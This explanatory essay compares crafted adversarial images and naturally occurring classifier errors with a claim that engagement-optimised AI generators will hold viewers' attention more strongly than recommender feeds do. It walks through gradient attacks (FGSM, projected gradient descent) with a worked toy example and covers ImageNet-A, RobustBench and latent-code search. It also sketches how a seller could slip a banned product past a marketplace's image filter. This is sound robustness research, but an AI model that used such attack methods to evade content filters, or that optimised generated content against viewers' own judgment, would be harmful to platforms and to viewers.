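# Crafted and naturally occurring adversarial inputs as a model for generated and selected content

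## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

Machine-learning models make mistakes on some inputs that people handle easily. Researchers can find such inputs by searching ordinary data, such as photographs from the web, and keeping the items that a model gets wrong. They can also build one by changing an input step by step and watching how the model responds. Unlike searching, building can produce inputs that nobody has ever photographed or written.

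Since 2022 several writers on AI have drawn a similar contrast in media. The feeds of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram mostly rank posts that people have made. Software that generates video, music or text could make items to order and keep adjusting them to hold a viewer as long as possible. The writers infer from this that generated feeds will hold attention far more strongly than ranked feeds.

### Inputs that fool a model

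An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong but a careful human would judge correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "school bus". Work on the subject in deep learning began with two papers, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, and *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They still come at the top of the reference list in recent papers such as *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025).

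A crafted input is one that somebody builds or alters by a search, using responses from the target or a stand-in to push the target toward a chosen outcome. For example, an attacker might take a photo of a cat and change the brightness of thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice. After each change he checks the classifier's confidence in "cat", keeps the change if the confidence fell, and repeats this until the label becomes "toaster". With white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals, he can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change every pixel at once to move the output most. With black-box access he sees only the responses and has to probe. He may then train a surrogate model, one that predicts the target's responses, and use it to craft the image.

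A naturally occurring adversarial example is an unaltered real-world input that a model gets wrong. One example is a photo of a squirrel behind a garden fence that a phone's photo app files under "birds". Researchers collect such examples by running a model over a large archive and keeping the inputs on which it fails, which is how they built the photograph collection ImageNet-A.

### Recommenders, generators and viewers

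A recommender chooses and orders existing items for each user. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in the creative industries, distinguishes it from search because it works from past usage instead of a typed query. A familiar example is the column of suggestions beside a YouTube video. In *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, a talk on the site's recommendation system, Devansh Tandon (2025) put YouTube's library at twenty billion videos and credited recommendations with a large majority of watch time. A recommender selects content by picking the highest-scoring items from a pool that it does not alter.

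A generator produces new items. Someone who types "a cat playing the violin on the moon" into a video model gets a clip that did not exist before. Generating the clip does not in itself make it good at holding attention. Generation becomes optimised only when feedback steers what the generator produces. On a commercial platform, that feedback is usually engagement, meaning clicks, watch time, replies, return visits and other measured behaviour that companies use as a stand-in for attention.

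The comparison pairs the two settings as follows.

| In machine learning | On a content platform |
|---|---|
| The classifier under attack | The viewer |
| A misclassification | Attention that the viewer gives against their own judgment |
| The dataset that a filter searches | The stock of existing posts |
| The attack algorithm | A generator that feedback steers toward engagement |

The comparison in the table is easy to confuse with research on adversarial attacks against recommenders. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy et al., 2024) describes attackers who invent user profiles and feed in doctored data so that the system recommends the wrong things. The recommender is the victim of those attacks, whereas in the table the victim is the person watching and the platform's own software takes the attacker's place.

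The second row of the table needs the most care. When a model classifies a photo of a cat, an outside standard determines whether it is wrong. There is no such standard for how a person should spend an evening, so the standard has to be the viewer's own considered judgment. Someone who watches for two hours and is glad of it has made no mistake, but someone who watches for two hours and later wishes they had stopped after ten minutes, as they intended, arguably has. The platform's log doesn't distinguish between these cases.

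When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and watching AI-generated clips, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test of roughly this kind in *Sora 2*. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives are better for having used the app, and OpenAI would discontinue it if it could not achieve that. In *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could optimise for this. He pointed out that six months of changes will have made the app a different product by the time OpenAI asks its users, and he expects firms to fall back on short-term measures, as they have before. If he is right, the attack algorithm in the fourth row optimises for all engagement, while the error in the second row covers only the engagement that viewers would themselves disown.

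### Four procedures

Selecting existing content and generating content to order are the two ends of a range. A platform can also use feedback at several points in between, and the distinction matters because different pieces of evidence concern different points. In what follows, *s*(*x*) denotes the score of an item *x*, such as the number of minutes a given viewer will probably spend on it.

1. Rank a fixed pool. The system holds a collection of existing items and shows the one with the highest *s*(*x*). Nothing outside the collection can appear. An ordinary feed of human-made clips works this way.
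2. Sample an unchanged generator and keep the best. The system draws *n* outputs and shows the top scorer, a method that engineers call best-of-*n* sampling. An advertiser who asks a music model for fifty jingles and keeps the one that test listeners replay most is doing this.
3. Search over prompts or latent codes with feedback. A latent code is the list of numbers from which many generators build an output. The system tries a prompt or code *z*, measures the score of the resulting item *G*(*z*), and uses that measurement to choose the next *z*. The generator *G* itself stays as it was.
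4. Retrain the generator's weights on feedback. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that fix how it behaves. The system changes them so that the average score of the outputs rises, after which even a plain prompt yields items that lean toward what scored well.

Procedure 2 counts as selection even though a machine makes every item, because the score is used only to choose which jingle to keep and doesn't affect how the model composes the next fifty. In procedures 3 and 4, the system repeatedly produces items, measures the response, and uses that measurement to produce the next ones. This closed-loop search is what makes an item crafted in the same sense as the doctored cat.

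Real products combine the procedures. OpenAI's description of the Sora feed, which Mowshowitz reproduces, lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals that personalise it. Those signals rank clips that users have already generated, so the feed as described applies procedure 1 to machine-made clips. Users do a little of procedures 2 and 3 by hand when they reword a prompt a few times and post the result they like best.

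The phrase "generative recommendation" can be confusing here, because in industry it often refers to procedure 1. YouTube's version, as Tandon describes it, starts from Google's language model Gemini. Engineers compress each video's title, description, transcript, sound and frames into a short string of tokens, called a Semantic ID, which serves as the video's name. They train Gemini further on sequences of videos that people watched, hiding some and having the model fill them in. To make a recommendation, the system gives the model a viewer's details, current video and watch history, and the model generates the Semantic IDs of videos to show next. It generates only these names, and the videos themselves are already on the site. In Tandon's example, the old system showed more men's races to a viewer watching an Olympic highlight, and the new model found related women's races that the old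 system had missed.

*Advances in Artificial Intelligence* calls the underlying technique generative retrieval and contrasts it with the older method of indexing, retrieving and then ranking. In *Generative Recommendation*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same term for a system that converses with users and generates new items for them, with short videos as the worked example. A platform reported to have adopted generative recommendation therefore may or may not be generating content. Tandon expected YouTube to move from recommending content to creating some of it for individual viewers, though he thought this was still "a bit away".

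### Who makes the argument

The fullest short statement comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. He raised the basic worry in a tweet of 30 August 2022, preserved in his *fave tweets wall*. He suggested that vision carries so much information into the brain, and connects closely enough to its reward systems, that AI-assisted art "may converge to wire-heading", the direct stimulation of reward without anything worth being rewarded for. He returned to the subject when Google released the video generator Veo 3. Blockchain.News' *Veo 3 AI Video Generation* (2025) dates his post to 2 June 2025, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes the relevant passage at length.

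Karpathy argues there that video platforms have until now ranked a finite set of clips that humans make at considerable expense. Creators learn what people like, algorithms learn which viewers to show each clip to, and together they form "a very, very poor optimizer", though one good enough to get people addicted to TikTok. A clip from Veo 3 is the output of a neural network, which is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in its weights or inputs would change the result. An engineer can therefore choose an objective, such as engagement, pupil dilation or the rate at which viewers click on advertisements, and use gradient descent to adjust the network's weights toward it (procedure 4) or only its inputs (procedure 3). He adds that repeatedly rewording prompts without changing the weights, which is procedure 3 without gradients, may already be a strong enough optimiser.

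Karpathy hedges all of this with "I expect" and "may be", and he gives no figure for how much stronger the new optimiser would be. He also moves rather quickly from a differentiable generator to a differentiable objective. The generator's pixels have a gradient with respect to its weights, but the objective also depends on a human viewer's response, and it is a separate question whether a viewer can supply anything like a gradient.

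The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, goes much further than the man it quotes and predicts something "10x or 100x more addictive" than anything now imaginable, but offers no measurement to support this. Its author says he wrote in August 2022 that large technology companies could develop algorithms a hundred times more powerful than TikTok's, and that he was thinking then of better recommenders, not AI video. Because he used the same multiplier for both, it is very unlikely to come from an analysis of what generation adds.

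Aransentin, a user of the forum LessWrong, describes a cruder machine that needs no gradient. It follows procedure 3, with a human crowd as the black box. A platform connects a music or video generator to an optimiser, which adjusts settings such as colour saturation, "cuteness" or the variety of the content. The platform shows the old and new versions to different groups of users (an A/B test), keeps the change if engagement rises by a statistically reliable amount, and begins the next test. Separate optimisers could serve separate groups, such as American girls of 16 to 18, and eventually single users, if content becomes cheap enough. Aransentin calls the product "hyperslop" and sees a forerunner in YouTube thumbnails, where years of A/B testing have produced staring, open-mouthed faces.

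Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, has done the most to spread the popular form of the contrast. *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (Carrigan, 2023) summarises him as describing a move "from machine curation to machine creation". In *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, Harris (2024) calls social media humanity's first contact with AI and generative models the second. Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality* quotes a prediction, in the same terms, that second contact will magnify the problems of first contact ten, a hundred or a thousand times. But the reasoning in Harris's essay differs from Karpathy's. Harris worries that generation makes content cheap, so that a handful of people can run a disinformation campaign or clone a voice for a scam, and that competition pushes companies to release products too early. He does not claim that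 an optimised generated item holds a viewer's attention better than the best existing one, and cheap content could do a great deal of damage even if that claim were false.

The companies know the argument too. Altman wrote that it is easy to imagine AI video ending in an "RL-optimized slop feed", and that his team had tried to design Sora to avoid it. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The phrase fits procedure 4 most naturally, although a platform could also use RL just to tune its ranking.

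### The premises

Neither Karpathy's passage nor Aransentin's post mentions adversarial examples. Both start from optimisation in general. The comparison with attacks on classifiers adds a field in which researchers have measured what crafting achieves over picking, and with that addition the argument runs:

1. Against machine-learning models, crafted inputs work much better than inputs picked from existing data.
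2. The reason is general. It lies in the difference between searching a space of possible inputs and choosing from a list, and does not depend on some peculiarity of image classifiers.
3. People have comparable weaknesses. Some possible images, sounds or texts would act on them as a superstimulus, an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than any natural one tested.
4. Generators can get the feedback they need to find such items, from viewers themselves or from a surrogate model of them.
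5. Existing posts resemble unoptimised data, so that the best of them fall far short of what is possible.

The conclusion is that generators which optimise for engagement will hold human attention much more strongly than recommenders can. Premise 5 has to hold even though creators already tune their work to their audiences, as Karpathy acknowledges when he counts them as part of the present optimiser.

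Published doubts about AI feeds mostly do not address these premises. Fortune (2025) covered the launch of Sora on 1 October, a week after Meta had opened Vibes, its own feed of AI clips. The launch set off much argument about whether anyone would want such a feed. Mowshowitz collects several replies, including one from the pseudonymous commentator roon, who held that an all-AI feed is a worse product than one that mixes human and machine content, and was not sure that machine-made slop does more harm than the human kind. The first point is surely right for procedure 1, since a ranker with a larger pool can always leave out the items it does not need. But it leaves open how strong the machine-made part of the mixture could become.

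Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, tired of his Sora feed quickly but found Vibes "genuinely compelling". This is one viewer's reaction to two new products. An early investor in the video app Vine, cited in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, thought Sora was more about making videos than watching them. If so, time spent in the app partly reflects the fun of making clips, and is a weaker measure of how well they hold people who only watch. Mowshowitz expected the novelty of making them to wear off. He still thought it very obvious that AI feeds, if optimised enough for the usual engagement metrics, would be worse for people than human-made ones, but he conceded that nobody has a controlled experiment on the effects of short video even in its present form.

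Another doubt is how much attention is left to win. Sentinel's list of topics on the future of recommenders includes both saturation in "human attention markets" and the shift from curation to generation. Heavy users already spend a fair share of the day on their feeds. The Algorithmic Bridge itself estimates that young people without jobs have at most 12 free hours a day, and imagines watch times rising from 3 hours to 12. That would be dreadful, but it is a fourfold increase, so "100x more addictive" cannot mean a hundred times as much viewing.

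## How much stronger are crafted attacks than naturally occurring errors?

Error counts alone don't clearly support the first premise, that crafting inputs is more effective than picking existing ones against machine-learning models. Researchers can push an ordinary image classifier below 10% accuracy with crafted images, but they have also pushed classifiers down to about 2% with unaltered photographs. Crafting does give the attacker more control over the outcome, and it still works on newer models, while most of the photographs no longer do.

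### Crafting an image with gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours, and returns a probability for every possible label. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 such numbers. Call the picture *x* and its correct label *y*. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) measures how badly the classifier does on the picture, and the usual choice is

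*L*(*x*, *y*) = −ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls toward 0. Engineers train a classifier by keeping the pictures fixed and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

For this he uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓ*L*, which is a list with one entry for each number in the picture. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. With white-box access, a computer can calculate all 150,528 entries in a single backward pass through the network.

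Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest way to use this list in their 2014 paper. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every number in the picture moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker chooses this budget, ε, in advance. A common budget for photographs is 4/255, so a brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 4.

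For example, suppose a toy classifier takes a picture of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and computes a score *z* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2*x*₄. It turns the score into a probability of "cat", *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), and answers "cat" if *p* is above 0.5. If the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3) really is a cat, its score is 0.9, so *p* is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. The gradient is −(1 − *p*) times the four coefficients, or (−0.58, 0.29, −0.29, 0.58), so the loss rises if the first and third pixels get darker and the other two get brighter. A single step with ε = 0.1 changes the picture to (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4) and lowers *p* to 0.57, which is still "cat" but close to the 0.5 threshold.

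A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

Here α is the size of one step. The projection Π takes any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε and moves it back to a difference of exactly ε. It also keeps every brightness within the valid range. The toy attack runs as follows with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

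| Step | Picture | Score *z* | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

After step 2 the classifier no longer outputs "cat". A third step would give (0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6), which is 0.3 away from the original, and the projection would return it to the values in the last row.

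In the toy example, one big step of 0.2 would have ended in the same place, because the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network the signs change as the picture changes, so many small steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, usually work better than one large step. The toy example also needs noticeable changes because it has only four pixels, whereas in a real photograph tiny changes to a great many pixels add up.

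An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "toaster", replaces *y* with "toaster" and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This lowers the loss for "toaster" and so raises its probability.

### Picking photographs that already fail

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used naturally occurring images instead. From the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they chose 200 so that confusing any two would be a serious error. Confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier proves little about a classifier, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a serious error. They then downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, relying on the labels that users had supplied.

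The researchers filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, a very common classifier. Each version classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times so that a few confusions wouldn't fill the collection. Finally, they checked the rest by hand and kept only clear pictures that showed a single class. The work took graduate students several months and produced the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A.

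Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, and 1,452 remained after the cap on repeated confusions. The students picked 80 of these and could have picked hundreds more with more time. Of the four procedures, this selection process is ranking a fixed pool, with the classifier's failure as the score.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch got 2.17%. They had used the same design to filter the images, but DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, also got only around 2%. Larger or newer designs did somewhat better. ResNet-152 reached 6.1%, its best variant 22.4%, and DeiT-base, from the quite different family of vision Transformers, 28.2%. The researchers estimated their own students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

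So pictures chosen to defeat one model also defeat others. Hendrycks and colleagues traced many of these failures to weaknesses the models shared. Classifiers relied heavily on colour and texture, and they associated objects with their usual surroundings, so a hummingbird feeder was enough to produce the label "hummingbird", and snow was enough to produce "shovel". In a series of frames of a swimming alligator, the labels included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

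Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tested how much an object's surroundings contribute to classifier errors. They noted that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small and to sit in cluttered or unusual settings, such as a stingray on a beach. They inspected 100 photographs with a tool that highlights the regions behind a classifier's answer. In about 70% of the errors, these regions did not overlap the object at all. The researchers then added a detector that finds candidate objects and passes them to the classifier one by one. This raised the accuracy of one network from 7.43% to 22.31%, and that of a much stronger one from 38.09% to 45.74%. Background is a large part of the problem but not all of it, since classifiers still did much worse than people after the researchers cropped the objects by hand.

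### Six meanings of "stronger"

A claim that one kind of attack is stronger than another could be an answer to any of these questions:

1. What share of the inputs fool the model?
2. Can the attacker start from whatever input he happens to have?
3. Can he choose which mistake the model makes?
4. How much does he have to change?
5. Does one pattern work on many inputs?
6. Does the attack also work on other models, including later ones?

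Crafted attacks and selected natural images make classifiers fail on about the same share of inputs. Researchers usually measure crafted attacks with AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the standard public leaderboard for defended models, describes it as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without special defences to below 10% accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy on the natural images in ImageNet-A is similarly low, at 2.17%. But ImageNet-A includes only images that had already been misclassified, so low accuracy was almost certain.

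Crafting works much more often than filtering when the attacker can't choose his input. AutoAttack causes errors on nearly every picture in an ordinary test set, while the ResNet-50 filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs. The remaining 11% understates how often the classifiers erred, since a photograph was kept only if both of them got it wrong on all ten crops. However, some of the kept photographs probably had a wrong label or showed several things at once, which would make the figure too high. Either way, an attacker who must use one particular image, such as a scan of a document that a bank has asked for, has a good chance of causing an error if he can use gradients. If he can only filter, he has to accept the classifier's output for that scan.

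Crafting and filtering differ just as much in how much control they give over the classifier's mistake. A filter can look for a chosen error, but it finds one only if someone has already taken a photograph that causes it. Natural errors are also unevenly distributed, as the many Persian cats labelled as lynxes show. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), a search found whichever error the researchers chose, even in classifiers hardened by adversarial training. This method mixes crafted images into the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly.

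The researchers took two hardened classifiers at a time and searched for a picture that the first would label as one thing and the second as another, such as a golden retriever and a container ship. BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, made every picture from a latent code, and the search changed the pictures only by adjusting 130 numbers that determine this code. Each round tried 22 candidates, measured the probability each classifier gave to its assigned label, and moved toward the best ones. A run lasted at most 500 rounds, or about 11,000 pictures, and used no gradients. This is the third of the four procedures, with classifiers in place of viewers.

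Two different labels from eight classes can be assigned to a pair of classifiers in 56 ways, and four classifiers form six pairs, which makes 336 combinations. The researchers wanted three pictures for each combination, or 1,008 in total. Eight runs per combination produced 991 of them, and a few extra runs produced the rest. The requirement was not very strict, since each classifier only had to prefer its assigned label to the other one, not to all 1,000, though the researchers kept the highest-scoring pictures. Sixty people then chose which of the two labels fitted each picture, and they largely agreed. The two classifiers disagree on every picture, so at least one always disagrees with the majority of people. Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), so none was reliably better than the others.

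Crafted attacks can also work with a much smaller change to the picture. An attacker with gradients can make a model misclassify a plain, well-lit photograph of a dragonfly that still looks like a dragonfly to a person. A photograph in ImageNet-A is difficult because the whole scene is different, and people can often see why. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistic that compares two collections of images. It is about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. *Beyond Accuracy* repeats an objection from earlier work that AutoAttack alters pictures enough to make them easy to detect. That matters for security, where a defender may screen uploads, but a picture that a screening program detects easily can still look normal to a person.

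In the toy classifier, one pattern works on every picture, because the direction of attack depends only on the signs of the four coefficients. Darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4 always lowers the "cat" score. In deep networks the best direction varies from one picture to the next, so a single pattern does less well than an attack designed for one picture, but researchers have found patterns that work on a large share of photographs. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of models that handle both pictures and text, includes a cruder test that needs no mathematics, in which the researchers print the name of a wrong class across the image. Natural errors can also carry over to other pictures when they have a common cause. An attacker who knows that a feeder makes the model more likely to answer "hummingbird" can hang feeders in other scenes, but he is then staging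 new photographs rather than just selecting existing ones.

The photographs transferred to other models better than crafted images did, at least at first. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work showing that images altered slightly to fool one model mostly fool only models from the same family, whereas their photographs fooled every family they tried. Crafted images can transfer too. Reznik and colleagues showed theirs to 17 hardened classifiers that had not been used in the search. These classifiers agreed with people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Some of the effect carried over, but it was much weaker than on the classifiers used in the search.

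### When an attacker has no need to craft

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an adversary may choose real-world images to fool a model, and that clean photographs reliably fool many models. If models consistently make the same natural errors, someone who only wants to cause an error doesn't need to craft an input.

A seller who wants to get a banned product past a marketplace's automatic image check can take forty ordinary photographs of it, against different backgrounds and from odd angles, test them on a free classifier at home, and upload the one that the classifier handles worst. He doesn't need gradients or access to the marketplace's own model, because the two classifiers share weaknesses. The photograph is unaltered, so the marketplace has no tampering to detect.

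This is a good argument, and it considerably limits the premise about crafted inputs. Picking is enough when the attacker can submit any of a large number of inputs and doesn't much mind which error he gets. A recommender is partly in that position. It can show any YouTube video that keeps the viewer watching, and doesn't have to make a particular one irresistible. But watching is the only outcome that counts, so its success depends on whether the pool already contains a video that is very good at keeping the viewer watching, just as the seller's depends on whether one of his forty photographs happens to work.

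### How the two problems have aged

Recent models classify most of the photographs correctly. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% on ImageNet-A for its largest model, which was trained on pictures and their captions, not on ImageNet's own labels. That is slightly above the students' estimated 90%. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images alone. With its weights frozen and only a simple classifier trained on top, it got 86.9%, and the largest Perception Encoder got 89.0% in the same kind of test.

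Defences against crafted images have improved much more slowly. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard lists each model's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under AutoAttack. The table below compares his figures with the ImageNet-A scores. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are datasets of very small images in 10 and 100 classes.

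| Test | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs | 2.17% (2019) | 92.6% (2025) |
| CIFAR-10, crafted, budget 8/255 | 59.53% (2019 model) | 75.28% (2024 model) |
| CIFAR-100, crafted, budget 8/255 | – | 44.78% (2024 model) |
| ImageNet, crafted, budget 4/255 | – | 62.12% (2024 model) |

The early CIFAR-10 figure comes from RobustBench's software page, and a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from about the end of 2020 has a best score of 65.87%. The best score has risen by less than ten percentage points since then. When Bunzel wrote in 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so part of the slowdown may be that fewer people submit models. Scores on ImageNet-A rose much faster. Li and colleagues reached 53.95% in 2021, and CoCa, a large Google model, reached 90.2% by 2022.

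Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best one for ImageNet gets 78.80%, 12.20 points less than the best undefended model. On average, robust ImageNet models score 8.52 points lower than undefended models of the same design. Models have not had to give up accuracy on ordinary pictures to do better on ImageNet-A, where scores rose as models got better in general. For example, fine-tuning the largest Perception Encoder on captioned videos raised its score from 91.2% to 92.6%, though the main purpose was to make it work on video. Small models with about 0.1 billion parameters in their image encoder still score only between 45% and 62%.

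This suggests that ImageNet-A was mostly a collection of hard cases. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the dataset's creators, also calls them "hard-negative examples", which is perhaps the better description. Models came to solve these cases as they improved in general, but the same has not happened with crafted images. Training against crafted images also doesn't reliably help with natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with adversarial training did slightly worse on ImageNet-A than one without it, 1.68% against 2.17%. Li and colleagues list a counterexample in which a larger network scored 44.70% with a variant of adversarial training and 38.09% without it.

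Training data is one of two differences that make the comparison in the table less fair than it looks. The Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used only the standard training set. Li and colleagues also warned that web data may overlap with the sites that supplied ImageNet-A, in which case a model may have been trained on some of the test photographs. Perhaps robust accuracy would also rise a good deal with as much training data. But more data without a defence does not seem to be enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used projected gradient descent to attack LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two large models that answer questions about pictures. Both lost accuracy, and LLaVA, which did better on the unaltered pictures, lost more.

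The other difference, which matters more for the argument about feeds, is that ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs that researchers picked to defeat ResNet-50, whereas AutoAttack runs a new search on every model. A fair comparison would repeat the filtering with a 2025 model in place of ResNet-50. The new filter would certainly find some failures among the millions of photographs on iNaturalist and Flickr. But it would have to discard many more pictures to find each one, and a growing share of what remained would be pictures that people also get wrong, which are not adversarial examples. Old crafted images would probably do badly against new models too, because they transfer poorly. Crafting still works because the attacker can repeat the search on any model and get pictures made for it. A repeated search keeps finding such pictures, while a fixed archive yields fewer and fewer, for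 mathematical reasons that have little to do with photographs.

Even the robust accuracies in the table are best cases for the defender. They apply only to small changes within the stated budget, and the pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated fall outside it. Their four classifiers had robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%, so the best one matched the top of the leaderboard, yet the search still found pictures that it classified differently from people. RobustBench's maintainers also invite outsiders to attack each entry with methods adapted to its defence, because a defence can end up fitted to AutoAttack alone. With language models, too, attacks adapted to a particular defence generally succeed much more often than a fixed collection of attack prompts.

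## Why does searching over possible inputs beat picking from a list?

A simple mathematical model shows why a repeated search keeps succeeding while a fixed archive yields less and less. In this model, lengthening a list raises its top score very slowly, whereas someone who builds an item can make many small features all raise its score. The second premise of the argument about feeds, that the advantage of building is general, depends on how far the model's assumptions hold outside image classification. Without some of them, picking can do as well as building, or better.

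### The best pick and the best build

Suppose that *d* numbers describe an item, and that a viewer or classifier responds to a weighted sum of them:

*s*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

For a video clip, the numbers might stand for brightness, tempo, the rate of cuts and so on. Suppose also that each number in a natural item is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the score of a random natural item follows the same distribution, whatever *d* is.

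The chance that one natural item scores above some level *t* is roughly e^(−*t*²/2), ignoring a smaller factor. A list of *N* items should therefore contain about *N* · e^(−*t*²/2) items above *t*, and the top score lies near the level where this count falls to 1:

*t* = √(2 ln *N*)

The formula gives 5.3 for a million items and 6.4 for a billion, slightly above the exact averages of about 4.9 and 6.1. Making the list a thousand times longer therefore adds little more than one standard deviation. In work with a system called XDream, researchers measured similarly slow growth when they picked images at random to excite neurons.

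Someone who builds an item can instead choose its direction while keeping it the same size as a natural one. The squares of a natural item's numbers add up to about *d*, so its length is about √*d*. The highest-scoring item of that length points in the same direction as the weights, *x* = √*d* · *w*. Its score is √*d* times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1, so the score is √*d*, or 10 in 100 dimensions.

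The built item doesn't have to look extreme in any single respect. If all 100 weights equal 0.1, the builder sets every number to 1, a level that about one natural clip in six reaches or exceeds in any given dimension, and the hundred contributions of 0.1 add up to 10. In a natural clip, some numbers are high and others low, so most of the contributions cancel and the total is usually within 1 or 2 of zero. Small contributions also add up when an attacker changes thousands of pixels by tiny amounts that all lower the score for "cat".

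The probability that a random natural item scores above 10 is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so a picker would need roughly 10²³ draws to find one. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of dimensions.

| Adjustable dimensions | Score of the built item | Random picks needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | about 3.5 million |
| 36 | 6 | about 1 billion |
| 100 | 10 | about 10²³ |
| 400 | 20 | about 4 × 10⁸⁸ |

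Picking from a list works better in few dimensions. If YouTube's twenty billion videos were random draws from this distribution, the best would score about 6.5, and a builder would need about 43 dimensions to match it. Beyond that, the builder's advantage grows quickly. To double the score, a builder needs four times as many dimensions, while a picker has to raise the length of the list to roughly the fourth power.

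The builder does have to learn the weights. If he can measure responses exactly, he can start from a neutral item, raise one number at a time and note how the response changes. In 100 dimensions this takes about a hundred measurements, compared with 10²³ for the picker. The builder needs far fewer because each measurement gives him a weight that applies to every possible item, while the picker learns only how one item scores. Real viewers respond less consistently, so a real builder would need many more measurements.

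The advantage depends on the response to one item giving clues to the response to others. Without those clues, measuring responses would not help anyone build a better item, and the builder could only try items at random.

### How close the nearest error is

The same geometry explains why classifiers make errors so close to pictures that they get right. Take a picture that a classifier labels correctly and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a plane in three dimensions, and lies at distance *D* from the picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

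*D* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. An error rate of 1% gives *D* = 2.33σ. But the noise itself has a length of about σ√*n* in *n* dimensions, which for the 150,528 numbers of an ordinary photograph comes to 388σ. So when random noise causes an error once in a hundred tries, a change in the right direction can cause one at about a 167th of the size.

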